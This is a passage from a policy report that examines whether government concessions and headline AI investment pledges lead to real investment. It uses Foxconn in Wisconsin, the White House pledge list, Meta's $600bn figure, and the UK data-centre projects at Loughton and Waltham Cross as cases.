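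The evidence on legal claims by investors is also mixed. Berge and Berger (2021), in *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?*, found that the effect of such cases depended on how capable the host's bureaucracy was. This partly fits the idea of regulatory chill, since a claim can deter officials only if someone in government understands it and considers it when drafting the next rule. Tienhaara and colleagues (2022), in *Investor-state disputes threaten the global green energy transition*, estimated that governments might have to pay up to $340bn in claims over cancelled oil and gas projects, but that figure doesn't measure how many governments have held back for fear of claims.

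### How often incentives change a company's decision

Researchers have studied tax breaks and subsidies more closely than lenient rules, because American states and cities offer thousands of these incentives and record many of the amounts. The central question, called additionality, is whether the company would have come anyway.

Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018). He concluded that a typical incentive changes between 2% and 25% of the decisions it is meant to influence, so at least three-quarters of the companies would have made a similar choice without the money. In the decision model, this is a gap between p1 and p0 of 0.02 to 0.25, which includes the 0.1 used in the earlier example.

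Because subsidies change a low share of location decisions, each additional job is expensive. Slattery and Zidar (2020), in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives*, found that the average subsidy negotiated with a single company was $178m for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $119,000 a job. If such subsidies change a quarter of decisions, each job that would not otherwise have come costs four times as much, about $475,000. If they change 2%, it costs nearly $6m. Large packages probably change more decisions than typical ones, so the lower figure is more realistic for deals of this size.

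Slattery and Zidar also compared the places that won each company with the runners-up. The winning places gained about 1,500 more jobs in the company's industry, which matches the average number promised, but Slattery and Zidar didn't find strong evidence of wider economic growth. An earlier study, *Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (Greenstone, Hornbeck and Moretti, 2010), was more favourable. It followed 47 large plant openings and found that existing factories in the winning counties were about 12% more productive five years later. Both comparisons measure what a place gains when a company arrives, but they don't establish that the subsidy brought it there.

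An arriving plant can also leave a local government with less to spend. Blonigen summarises his study with David Figlio, which covered South Carolina counties between 1980 and 1995. It found that foreign manufacturing plants raised local wages much more than domestic investment did, but county spending per resident fell and money moved away from schools. These effects belong in V, the net local benefit in the decision model, and a minister who counts only the jobs will overestimate V.

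Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky argue in *Incentives to Pander* (2018) that politicians keep offering incentives that rarely change companies' decisions because the offers let them claim credit for investment that was coming anyway and protect them from blame if it goes elsewhere. In their survey experiments, voters judged a governor more favorably for having offered an incentive, even when the company chose another state. They also found that elected mayors in American cities offered larger incentives with weaker oversight than professional managers appointed by city councils.

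In the decision model, these politicians concede mainly for A, the value of the announcement, and the city comparison supports this account. The same motive could lead a minister to soften a rule. A lenient rule is a more attractive concession than a subsidy for a politician who wants credit without scrutiny, because a subsidy eventually appears in a budget, where auditors can find it, while a decision not to introduce an AI bill involves no spending.

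However, Bartik's range doesn't apply directly to AI rules. He studied offers from states and cities, and a company choosing between two American states can often get similar tax breaks in both. A national copyright exception might be worth more to an AI developer than any local tax break, and few countries offer the same terms.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In July 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many of Apple's products, announced at the White House that it would invest $10bn in a Wisconsin factory making large display screens and create up to 13,000 jobs. President Trump and the state's governor, Scott Walker, attended. Within two months Walker had signed a law offering the company about $3bn: $2.85bn in tax credits, which the state would pay in cash if Foxconn owed too little tax to use them, and $150m in sales tax exemptions. The credits alone were worth about $219,000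 for each promised job. The legislature's budget office estimated that the state wouldn't recover its costs until 2043.

The law also exempted the project from the state's environmental impact statement requirement and let Foxconn fill certain wetlands without a state permit, though the company had to provide two acres of replacement wetland for each acre filled. This is close to a clear example of an explicit exchange, since lawmakers put subsidies and exemptions for one announced project into a single law.

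Foxconn soon scaled back its plans. In 2018 it switched to a smaller type of screen factory, and in January 2019 an executive told Reuters that the company could not compete in making television screens in the United States. It put up buildings in the village of Mount Pleasant, including one of about a million square feet and a large glass globe intended as a data centre, but it never began the screen production it had promised.

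The state lost little because the contract let Foxconn claim back part of its spending on wages, buildings and equipment only if it had hired a minimum number of eligible workers by the end of each year. For 2018 the minimum was 260 and the company fell short, so it received nothing. For 2019 the minimum was 520. Foxconn said it had met the target, but the Wisconsin Economic Development Corporation, the state agency that ran the contract, counted 281 eligible workers and refused to pay.

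In April 2021 Foxconn and Walker's successor, Tony Evers, agreed to a new contract. Foxconn would invest $672m and create 1,454 jobs, and could earn up to $80m in credits in return. These figures were about 7% of the original investment, 11% of the original jobs and less than 3% of the original credits. The maximum credit per job fell from about $219,000 to about $55,000. Later that year the agency approved a first payment of about $29m.

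Wisconsin paid only after checking, so it gave out almost no credits when Foxconn failed to hire. These terms worked better than a clawback would have, because a state that pays first has to sue to recover the money from a company that may have spent it or left.

The contract didn't protect everyone. Mount Pleasant and Racine County bought land, some of it from homeowners who didn't want to leave, and paid for water and sewer lines, and the state widened roads. Together these governments spent several hundred million dollars before it was clear what Foxconn would build. Mount Pleasant had one safeguard of its own, an agreement that Foxconn would pay property tax from 2023 as if its site were worth at least $1.4bn. The environmental exemptions didn't depend on hiring, so Foxconn kept them when it missed its targets.

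The site later attracted a larger investor, Microsoft, which began buying land there in 2023. In May 2024 President Joe Biden visited as the company announced a $3.3bn data centre project. Supporters of the original deal can fairly say that the roads and pipes helped, but that doesn't show that the 2017 concessions produced the data centre. Microsoft was building data centres in many places, and Wisconsin had offered the credits for a screen factory.

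### How much promised investment arrives

A single failure doesn't show how often companies keep their promises. Commercial databases of announced projects are of limited help because they mostly record what companies have said they will do. Kim and colleagues used one of them, fDi Markets, and needed customs records for each company's products to confirm that the Vietnamese projects had led to production.

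According to Chinese government figures, foreign investors had signed contracts worth about $943bn by the end of 2003 and had actually brought in about $501bn, or 53% of the contracted amount.

The rate depends heavily on how one computes it. In 1993, during an investment boom, foreign companies signed contracts worth about $111bn and brought in about $28bn, a rate of 25%. In 1999 they signed only $41bn but brought in $40bn, a rate of 98%, mostly because money was still arriving under older contracts. Neither figure measures how reliable investors were that year. The cumulative rate of 53% avoids most of this distortion but is still somewhat too low, because companies that signed in 2002 or 2003 had little time to spend. The same problem affects any attempt to judge AI pledges a year or two after firms announce them.

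Slattery and Zidar's comparison suggests a higher rate, since the average winning place gained about as many jobs as the company had promised. But those companies had negotiated subsidies, and many such deals pay out only as the jobs appear. The Chinese figures also cover signed contracts, which bind a company more than a press release does. For a pledge announced without a contract, 53% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

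## How to take a headline figure apart

A delivery rate such as China's 53% is useful only if the headline figure measures investment, and many headline figures don't. To check, a reader can ask who produced the figure, which years and which country it covers, what it counts, how much of it the firm had already planned, how much is counted twice, and what obliges the firm to invest. The United States is the best place to try these questions, because the White House published a list of the pledges it takes credit for and several outsiders have checked the entries.

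### Who produced it, and for which years and country

No list of investments supports President Trump's own totals. *Trump says the US secured at least $18 trillion worth of investments* (Jacobson and Karmia, 2025), a PolitiFact fact-check, collected them. He claimed nearly $3tn on his second day in office, "close to $10 trillion" by May 2025, and between $18tn and $22tn by the end of the year. The White House page always listed far less. It showed $5.1tn in May, of which about $4.3tn was newly pledged, according to *Has Donald Trump secured $10 trillion in investments for U.S.?* (Jacobson and Czopek, 2025), and $9.6tn in November.

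The period covered by the claim also changed. In October Trump expected $21tn or $22tn by the end of his term, but CBS News' *Trump touts over $20 trillion in new U.S. investments* quotes him in November promising $21tn, invested or committed, "in one year". The White House gave no calculation when the Associated Press asked about an earlier figure of $17tn, according to a copy of the agency's story in Value the Markets' *Trump says the US has secured $17 trillion in new investments*. Nobody can check a total that isn't itemised, so only the $9.6tn is worth taking apart.

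The entries on the page come from companies, foreign governments and, in one large case, officials predicting what companies will do. The page credits European Union firms with $600bn, but the joint statement behind that figure says only that European companies "are expected to invest" that much by 2028. Washington Examiner's *Trump's tapestry of trade and tariff figures doesn't add up* found that the EU had described firms as having "expressed interest". The European Commission can't order companies to invest in the United States. A company that supplies its own number may also have a reason to choose a large one, as Apple did when it was seeking relief from tariffs.

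Long periods make pledges look bigger. A later version of the list, the White House's *President Trump Has Secured Trillions of Dollars in New Investments*, gives IBM $150bn over five years and the drug company AbbVie $10bn over ten. IBM's total is fifteen times AbbVie's, but its annual amount, $30bn against $1bn, is thirty times as large. The list also includes $340bn that Amazon said it had already invested in the United States the previous year.

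The country matters because companies usually publish their total worldwide spending but make pledges to one host at a time. A company can promise several hosts a share of the same budget, and its published total won't show which of them received the money.

### What the figure counts

In November 2025 Bloomberg Economics reviewed the 137 entries on the White House page. It accepted about $7tn as real investment pledges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seeing Fact vs Fiction in Trump Investment Claims* (2025). The remaining $2.6tn included agreements to buy natural gas, trade targets, and ordinary business costs like training staff.

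The White House presents the total as investment in America, but two of the ten largest entries are broader than that. Qatar's $1.2tn is an "economic exchange" between Qatar and the United States, with no stated Qatari share. India's $500bn is a target for annual trade in both directions by 2030, so American purchases of Indian goods appear to count towards the total.

Roughly half of the $7tn came from foreign governments and companies based abroad, and less than 4% of that half was for specific projects. The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes tariffs, gives Bloomberg's breakdown: $128bn for specific projects, $900bn for future investment funds and $2.5tn not yet specified. The other $3.5tn was private, and about $2.9tn of it was tied to AI.

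A private pledge can also mix kinds of spending that are worth different amounts to the host. *Capital spending* is what a firm spends on lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Constructing buildings employs local workers, but much of the money for chips leaves the host country. Leases are harder to trace, because the company that rents a data centre and the landlord that builds it can both announce the same project. Wages may cover people the firm already employs. Purchases can include parts from suppliers or an existing factory. For example, one entry on the White House list is an Indian company's $36.5m acquisition of a plant in Baltimore.

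Amazon's $340bn must include a lot besides capital spending. Goldman Sachs put the largest cloud companies' combined worldwide capital spending at $106bn for the third quarter of 2025, so one company could hardly have spent $340bn on buildings and equipment in a single country in a year.

### What was already planned, and what appears twice

The chip maker Micron appears on the list with $200bn, but a company spokesman told CBS News that it had announced $120bn of that in 2022, with support from a subsidy law signed by President Biden. GlobalFoundries, another chip maker, appears with $16bn, of which $3bn was new. The two entries total $216bn, and $83bn of that, or 38%, was new.

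Goldman Sachs tried to make the same separation for the whole list in May 2025, when companies had pledged about $2tn and foreign governments $4.2tn. According to Benzinga's *Trump's $6 Trillion Investment Deals Face Reality Check*, the bank's analysts, who forecast individual companies' spending, judged that 69% of the corporate investments probably overlapped with earlier plans and 6% were mostly new.

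The bank's economists, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong, then estimated what the pledges would add to the economy. They first removed purchases of goods, partnerships and previously announced projects, which left about $135bn a year of physical investment and research. They reduced this to about $30bn a year, or 0.1% of national output, based on how often such projects had gone ahead in the past and what the analysts told them. Neither Benzinga nor *A Multitrillion-Dollar Wave of Investment?* (Brown, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report on the same note, gives the delivery rate the economists used. The $30bn is 22% of the $135bn, but that share reflects both the delivery rate and the analysts' comments, so it isn't comparable with the Chinese 53%.

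Briggs and Dong also found "near zero correlation" between the size of companies' pledges and analysts' estimates of their spending. If the pledges had contained new information, analysts should have raised their forecasts for the companies that pledged most. This test depends on the forecasts being good, and Goldman Sachs itself later pointed out that they weren't. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected the big cloud companies' capital spending to grow by about 20%, and it grew by more than 50% each year. Demand for AI explains the extra spending at least as well as a promise to the president does.

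Spending that is new for a company may also replace someone else's. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports that Goldman economists put AI investment at about $600bn for 2026. They found that it displaced some other technology investment and construction, partly by making borrowing more expensive for companies. They thought the effect was smaller than one might expect, but a new $10bn data centre still adds somewhat less than $10bn to the country's investment.

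Double counting can be a mistake, as when the White House listed a $3bn pledge by the food company Kraft Heinz twice. More often it comes from supply chains. Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre for $10bn and spends $6bn of that on Nvidia chips made in America. The cloud company can announce $10bn, and Nvidia can include the $6bn in the value of the AI equipment it has promised to produce, so the list shows $16bn for a $10bn project. The White House list includes $500bn from Nvidia and another $500bn from Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to build data centres. Bloomberg warned that many pledges were for overlapping projects involving several companies, which made it hard to say how much the list counted more than once.

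One outside total suggests that the AI pledges on the White House list are too high, or at least premature. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, by the Federal Reserve economists Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), puts all announced plans for American data centres at just over $1tn in autumn 2025. Most of the costs in its data cover equipment as well as buildings. The AI-related private pledges on the White House list were almost three times as large. Some of the gap has legitimate causes, since companies had not yet planned individual sites for 2028 and may have counted research and wages, but double counting probably explains part of it.

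The list has simpler errors too. It puts the Chinese company Kingsun's factory in North Carolina at $80bn, between entries of $85m and $75m, so the right figure is almost certainly $80m. It also includes a $457bn transformer plant as part of Hitachi's $1bn investment.

### What binds the firm

Pledges differ in what happens if the firm does nothing. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A speech. An executive or a politician says a number aloud. Nobody can enforce it, and people may later disagree about what it covered.
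2. A press release. The company has chosen its words, so the verbs deserve attention. Stargate's partners said that they would invest $100bn "immediately" but only that they intended to invest the full $500bn.
3. A memorandum of understanding. Both sides have signed it, as with the UK-US technology deal.
4. A signed contract. Someone can go to court, though often not the host. A company building a data centre has contracts with builders, landlords and chip suppliers, who can claim compensation if it cancels.
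5. A contract with a clawback. This protects the host itself.

Companies sometimes announce a deal before it reaches the fourth step. In December 2025 Nvidia's finance chief said the company had not yet finalised its $100bn deal with OpenAI, according to a Reuters report that Jacobson and Karmia cite.

Even the fifth step doesn't force anyone to build. Foxconn never made its screens, although Wisconsin's contract was stricter than a clawback. A strong contract limits what the host loses and sets in advance what cancelling will cost the firm, which should discourage companies that aren't serious.

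Most of the pledges on the American list are on the lower steps. The Cato Institute cites an analysis by the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another think tank, which found that the agreements with foreign governments "lack clear enforcement mechanisms". The threat of higher tariffs holds these governments to their promises, but only as long as a president is willing to carry it out. Japan's agreement is the most specific. Its first projects came to $36bn, less than 7% of the $550bn promised, and some of that may be loans.

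A company that has only issued a press release can delay the investment. The French shipping company CMA CGM promised $20bn for American shipping in March 2025. Almost a year later it had added one ship to its American-flagged fleet, partly because of high American shipbuilding costs, according to New York Times reporting summarised by the Cato Institute. Companies also drop firmer plans. Brandsaas and colleagues studied American data-centre projects that had an estimated cost in a commercial construction database, and found that developers had historically abandoned about a third of them at the planning stage.

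### The White House's defence

White House spokesman Kush Desai responded to the reviews by saying that Trump had secured "trillions in investments", along with trillions in commercial opportunities for American companies and trillions in new export opportunities. He dismissed the criticism as "media nitpicking", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Big Investment Brag Is Off by About $14 Trillion*. His statement is easier to defend than the president's because it separates investment from trade, but it doesn't explain why the White House counted both as investment in its total.

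There is a better case for the tally than the one Desai made. Bloomberg Law says even $7tn of pledges would be "an impressive haul". fDi Intelligence, a data service cited by CBS News, found that foreign companies promised more than $270bn of American investment between January and October 2025, over twice as much as in the same months under Biden. The pledges also cover future spending, so spending in 2025 can't show whether the companies will keep them. The Biden administration made similar claims. Biden credited his chip subsidies with $640bn of private investment, a figure based on what companies had announced.

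The 2025 figures contradict the claim that the money had already arrived. According to a second Cato Institute article, Kelly Loeffler, who runs the Small Business Administration, told a cabinet meeting that the $18tn had "created an economic boom". But foreign companies made about $145bn of new direct investment in the first half of 2025, compared with $144bn a year earlier. Total private investment was on course for about $5.4tn, up by roughly $100bn.

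Trump also says his tariffs brought in the pledges. This is hardest to believe for AI, which accounts for most of the private money. Companies were building data centres before he took office, and the Cato Institute points out that these centres rely heavily on imported equipment that his administration exempted from tariffs.

### Meta's $600bn

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the $600bn figure at a White House dinner in September 2025, when Trump asked how much the company would spend in the United States. A live microphone later caught him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted to go with. Critics took this to mean that he had chosen the number to suit the occasion. Zuckerberg said he had earlier briefed Trump on two totals, one up to 2028 and a larger one up to the end of the decade, and didn't know which one the question was about. Meta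 repeated the $600bn in a press release in November. The White House list describes it as money for AI technology, infrastructure and "workforce expansion" by 2028.

Meta's accounts allow a rough test. Meta reported capital spending of $72.2bn for 2025, including payments on finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases. For 2026 it expected between $135bn and $145bn, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). If the pledge covers capital spending from January 2025, and 2026 comes out at $140bn, then

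600 − 72.2 − 140 = 387.8

so Meta would have to spend about $388bn in 2027 and 2028 together. The answer changes a good deal with what one assumes the pledge means. The 80% and the $40bn in the table are invented for illustration.

| What the $600bn covers | Capital spending needed in 2027 and 2028 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide capital spending from January 2025 | $388bn | $194bn |
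| Worldwide capital spending from January 2026 | $460bn | $230bn |
| American capital spending from January 2025, if 80% of Meta's total is American | $538bn worldwide | $269bn |
| Worldwide capital spending from January 2025, plus $40bn a year of wages and running costs | $228bn | $114bn |

The first row requires capital spending to grow by about 24% a year after 2026, which looks modest for a company whose spending roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. The third row is closer to what Zuckerberg said, because the pledge was for the United States and Meta's published totals are worldwide. It requires growth of about 52% a year, which Meta would struggle to pay for out of its own income. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly double the level of a year earlier, while revenue rose 26%. Meta also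 spent $2.12bn more cash than it brought in that quarter.

The pledge includes "workforce expansion", so Meta might count wages and running costs towards it. If it counts $40bn a year of these, as in the fourth row, it could cut its capital spending by almost a fifth from the 2026 level and still say it had kept the pledge.

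## How to check what was built

Meta's accounts show how much the company spends, but not whether it has built a particular data centre in a particular country. To find that out, a reader has to check the records for the site, which usually appear in a set order as the owner acquires the land, applies for planning permission, arranges a grid connection, builds, installs computers and starts selling a service. Later records are generally better evidence, because the company has spent more by then and would lose more by stopping.

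### The records a data centre leaves

In England and Wales, anyone can buy a copy of a plot's title register from HM Land Registry for a few pounds. It names the owner and any lender with a claim on the land, and often gives the price. A title proves that a company could build on the site, but not that it intends to. The owner may be a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, which readers can look up at Companies House, the company register. The registry can take months to enter a new owner, so the land may have been sold even if the title still names the old one.

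Councils publish planning applications online. Google's application for a site on North Weald Airfield in Essex, *EPF/0849/25*, describes up to two data centre buildings with as much as 77,148 square metres of floor space, along with emergency generators and electricity substations. North Weald Bassett Parish Council's *Google Data Centre* (2025) dates the application to May 2025 and the outline permission to 10 December. Outline permission means that the council accepts a data centre there in principle. Google asked the council to settle only the access to the site, so it still has to submit the design of the buildings before it can start work. Outline permission costs little compared with a data centre, and a landowner may seek it just to raise the value of the land. Later applications about drainage or construction traffic are stronger evidence that a company will build, since developers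 seldom submit them until they are nearly ready to start.

The grid connection is the record that people most often misread. A network company offers a connection, the developer accepts, and years may pass before any electricity flows. Public registers of connections mostly list power stations and batteries, so outsiders usually learn about a data centre's place in the queue from the company or from journalists. A place in the queue is weak evidence that the data centre will be built. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports figures from Ofgem, the energy regulator, showing that contracted offers to large electricity users rose from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Data centres accounted for at least 80 GW of this, more than Britain's entire peak demand. London, one of Europe's main data centre markets, had about 1 GW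 in operation in 2025, according to Buro Happold (2026), an engineering consultancy.

Ofgem has proposed that developers pay a deposit to hold a place in the queue for a grid connection. They would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt (MW) when they accept an offer, get the money back when the site receives power, and lose it if they leave early. For a 90 MW data centre, the deposit would be between £21m and £64m. Slaughter and May's *Pay to Stay* (2026) predicts that the deposit and stricter deadlines will cause "an outright cull". If Ofgem adopts the plan, a place in the queue will be much better evidence that a developer intends to build.

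Construction is easier to check, because anyone can visit the site or compare satellite images taken a few months apart. A company's annual accounts may also list assets under construction, although they rarely separate one site from another. But a finished building may still be empty, and most of the money in an AI data centre goes into the equipment inside.

Equipment is the hardest part for outsiders to check. HM Revenue & Customs publishes the names of importers by type of goods, but not how much each one bought or which building the goods went to. The buyer's accounts, an auditor's report or a lender's prospectus may help. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so it deserves more trust than a press release.

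The last thing to check is whether the service is running. Cloud companies show customers which locations they offer, and the Valuation Office Agency adds finished buildings to the list that councils use to charge business rates. These sources may still not show whether a company has filled the site or switched on only one hall.

### What the September 2025 package contained

RUSI put Microsoft's part of the British package at £22bn, Nvidia's at £11bn and Google's at £5bn. These three add up to £38bn, although officials announced £31bn for all the companies together. The UK government's press release explains the difference, because it gives sums for seven companies and Nvidia is not one of them. In billions of pounds:

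22 (Microsoft) + 5 (Google) + 1.5 (CoreWeave) + 1.4 (Salesforce) + 1 (AI Pathfinder) + 0.5 (BlackRock) + 0.04 (Scale AI) = 31.4

Officials therefore reached their total without Nvidia. Adding its £11bn would have counted the same projects twice, as probably happened on the White House list. The 120,000 chips Nvidia announced for Britain included up to 60,000 from Nscale, a British data centre company, some of them for a site at Loughton in Essex that Microsoft was to fund. Nvidia's £11bn works out at about £92,000 per chip, close to the figure of about £87,000 at Loughton (£2bn for 23,040 chips). The £11bn therefore probably represents the cost of whole data centres, which other companies had also announced as their own investments. Loughton alone could appear in the pledges of Nscale, Microsoft and Nvidia.

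AFP's *US tech deals alongside Trump's UK visit* (2025) gives the total as $42bn, which is the £31bn converted into dollars. The seven British sums plus Nvidia's £11bn coincidentally add up to about £42bn.

Much of the £31bn was not meant for new buildings. Microsoft wrote that its $30bn covered the four years from 2025 to 2028 and that only half was capital spending. The other half would support its existing operations, including 6,000 employees. Without that half, about £20bn remains, which still includes Google's research and engineering costs and Salesforce's spending on its British business. Microsoft also started counting more than eight months before the announcement, so it had already spent part of the money that officials described as new. In June 2026 Microsoft converted the same $30bn into £23bn, which added £1bn to the pledge in pounds, though the company had promised nothing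 more.

The government's running totals raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Officials wrote in September 2025 that the £31bn came on top of £44bn under the same government. In January 2026, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) infographic gave £68bn "pledged" since January 2025, and by March the technology department said the AI sector had "attracted" more than £100bn since the government took office. When an MP asked for a breakdown, Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied on 30 March that the £100bn was the amount firms had pledged, but did not break it down.

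The same site can be counted more than once in such a total. CoreWeave's £1.5bn pledge in September 2025 included a data centre in Scotland with the British company DataVita. In January 2026 ministers named the two companies' Lanarkshire site an AI Growth Zone, an area where the government tries to speed up planning and power for data centres. They told the UK Parliament that private investment there was £8.2bn. Unless officials subtracted the earlier sum, part of the £1.5bn may be counted twice.

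### Loughton, from pledge to withdrawal

Nscale first announced Loughton in January 2025. A government press release on AI investment that month said the company would spend $2.5bn on British data centres over three years and had signed a contract to build the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre, meaning one under British control, by 2026.

Epping Forest District Council had already given the site outline permission in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*. The application, EPF/1165/22, dates from 2022. In September 2025 Nscale announced that it had bought the land, and said the purchase "confirmed" its investment.

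According to The Next Web (2026), Guardian reporter Aisha Down visited the site in March 2026 and found a working scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. The Guardian described the British data centre drive as riddled with "phantom investments". It reported that promised jobs were unaccounted for and that some facilities might not be new, including centres that CoreWeave and the government had presented as new.

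Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026) reports that the department, in its reply, rejected the phrase "phantom investments" and cited the £100bn. But it acknowledged that no contract was in place for Nscale's $2.5bn, despite the press release, and said it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". That admission matters more than the state of one site, because the government was adding up the pledges without checking whether companies kept them.

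When an MP asked in October 2025 how the department would track partnerships under the wider technology deal, Narayan pointed to a planned working group of British and American ministers (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2025). The group would oversee joint initiatives between the two governments. No minister promised to check whether a company had put up a building.

Large data centres often take two years or more to build, so an unbuilt site 14 months after an announcement would not normally be a scandal. But Nscale had said the site would be running by the end of 2026, which left it about nine months to replace a scaffolding yard with a data centre.

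The opening date moved several times. Eastern Eye reported that Nscale had delayed it to early 2027 to get Nvidia's newest processors, which is a commercial choice. On 13 July, *Nscale's £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (Pratty, 2026) reported that the power supply would not be ready for the 2027 opening either, and that Nscale was in talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian company, about powering the site. *Britain's flagship AI data centre can't get the power to switch on*, in The Next Web, said the site had won a 90 MW grid connection, while Pratty wrote that it was still awaiting one. Both are right if the site had a connection agreement but was not yet receiving electricity.

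In October the date for the project's power supply slipped to the 2030s, and the BBC reported that Microsoft had ended its involvement. Microsoft said the decision "relates to a single site" (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Four months earlier, the head of Microsoft's British business had written that the company's investment would deliver the Loughton supercomputer (Hardman, 2026, *Building the foundations of the UK's intelligence economy*). Nscale says it still intends to build there and is looking for other sources of power.

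Patrizio gives early 2027 as the original opening date, but the government gave 2026 in its January 2025 release. Later reports on a delayed project often repeat the most recent deadline instead of the first, so anyone measuring a delay should go back to the earliest announcement.

By October 2026 the Loughton project had the first three records on the trail: Nscale's announcement of the land purchase, outline permission from the council and a connection agreement. Those records alone would have made the project look well advanced.

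### British sites that went further

Google's data centre at Waltham Cross in Hertfordshire is the best candidate for a delivered project, because the government's September 2025 release announced its opening. But Google had bought the land in 2020 and announced the $1bn project in January 2024. The site is realised investment but poor evidence of additionality, because the company had committed itself before the state visit and before Starmer's government took office. The opening also doesn't prove that Google has spent the £5bn it pledged, which covers two years and includes research and engineering staff.

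Hardman wrote in June 2026 that data centres at two other Microsoft sites, in Acton, west London, and Newport, south Wales, were "nearing completion". Hardman published photographs of both and presented them as results of the $30bn pledge. However, Microsoft could hardly have got both that far in the nine months since the pledge, so it must have begun the work earlier. Both sites count towards the total because Microsoft started its four-year period in January 2025.

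CoreWeave's centres show why the word "new" should be used carefully. The company often rents space in data centres that others own and fills it with chips. This brings expensive equipment into the country and can create new computing capacity, but it involves little construction and few building jobs. If Richardson's evidence to MPs is right, the technology deal also can't have produced two of the British sites.

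### Stargate in the United States

Stargate, whose partners announced their $500bn plan at the White House in January 2025, is harder to follow than Loughton. It is a brand for several partnerships, and its members publish no joint accounts showing how much they have spent, so a reader has to check each site separately.

The flagship site is in Abilene, Texas, where the developer Crusoe planned eight buildings with 1.2 GW of capacity. Crusoe started construction in June 2024, seven months before the announcement. In September 2025, OpenAI said that part of the site was already running AI work on Nvidia computers, which Oracle had begun delivering that June. The partners also named five more sites that September, bringing their plans to nearly 7 GW and more than $400bn over three years. Abilene's eight buildings account for about 17% of that capacity.

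Financial records account for only part of the $500bn pledged. Crusoe and its partners raised about $15bn for the buildings and power equipment at Abilene, and the Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle planned to spend about $40bn on chips for the site. Together these come to about $55bn, or 11% of the pledge. Lenders had only promised some of this money and Oracle had only planned to spend the rest, so the total is the most the partners could have spent under those arrangements by then.

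Several independent records track the Abilene site. Texas's licensing department publishes building projects with their estimated costs and dates, and the state's environmental regulator publishes permits for on-site gas turbines. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counts cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power a data centre can use. In late 2025 it expected Abilene to reach about 1 GW around the middle of 2026. The method estimates how much computing a site could support, which may be more than its owner is running.

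In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped an expansion at Abilene beyond the 1.2 GW, after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for another of the partners' sites. The developer and landowners sued, and the township settled the following month, which let the project go ahead.

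### A Gulf project

Stargate UAE has left fewer records to check. OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and their partners announced it in May 2025, a week after Trump visited Abu Dhabi. They planned 1 GW of computing capacity on a 5 GW campus and expected the first 200 MW in 2026. The announcement gave a capacity rather than a sum of money. Capacity is easier to check than spending because it can be estimated from satellite images of a building's cooling plant.

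Outsiders can't search Abu Dhabi's land and planning records as they can in England. But they can follow US export decisions, because American law requires a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to the Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department said it had authorised G42, the Emirati company building the campus, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, they would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the first phase's power capacity. The campus could receive more chips than this, because American companies operating there can hold their own licences. A licence only permits a sale, though, and the buyer may never complete it.

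### How projects can fail while spending soars

The accounts of the largest companies show heavy spending behind the AI building boom, despite local failures. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410bn on lasting assets in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. For 2026 Amazon planned about $220bn, Alphabet up to $205bn, Microsoft about $170bn and Meta up to $145bn, as Fortune reported in October 2026. The total of up to $740bn would be about 80% more than in 2025. These figures cover the whole world and include some things besides AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. But by October a company has little time left to miss its plan for the year, so these totals are much closer to realised investment than a headline pledge is.

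Companies' total spending can rise even when some host governments don't get the investment they expected, because companies can move the money to other countries. Suppose a company needs ten data centres and announces 20 possible sites in five countries. If half of the sites fall through for lack of electricity, the company still builds ten and spends its whole budget. Some host governments get nothing, even though shareholders see no shortfall.

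Nscale and Microsoft are a small example of this. Ingham reports that the prospectus for Nscale's planned New York listing disclosed agreements with Microsoft that run until 2033 and are worth $44bn, more than the whole British package. The companies are working together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. According to Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO*, Nscale has agreed to install more than 66,000 Nvidia chips for Microsoft in Portugal alone. That is nearly three times as many as Loughton would have had.

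The amounts in any one country are also small for companies of this size. Microsoft's $15bn of British capital spending is $3.75bn a year, or about 2% of what it planned to spend worldwide in 2026. Loughton's £2bn is less than 0.4% of the four companies' $740bn. A minister may treat such a project as a national achievement even though the company could drop it without changing its spending forecast.

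The companies making the pledges also differ in their finances. The four largest can pay for much of their building from their own income, though Meta and Alphabet have lately spent more cash than they brought in. Nscale lost $1bn in the first six months of 2026 on revenue of $140.6m. Patrizio reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of Nscale's contracts. A young company that depends on two customers may not be able to finish a site if one of them leaves.

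### What held the projects up

| Pledge | Date | Sum | Stage reached | Reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nscale, Loughton | January 2025 | £2bn | Land, outline permission and a grid agreement; Microsoft left in October 2026 | Grid power not expected until the 2030s; earlier, a wait for newer chips |
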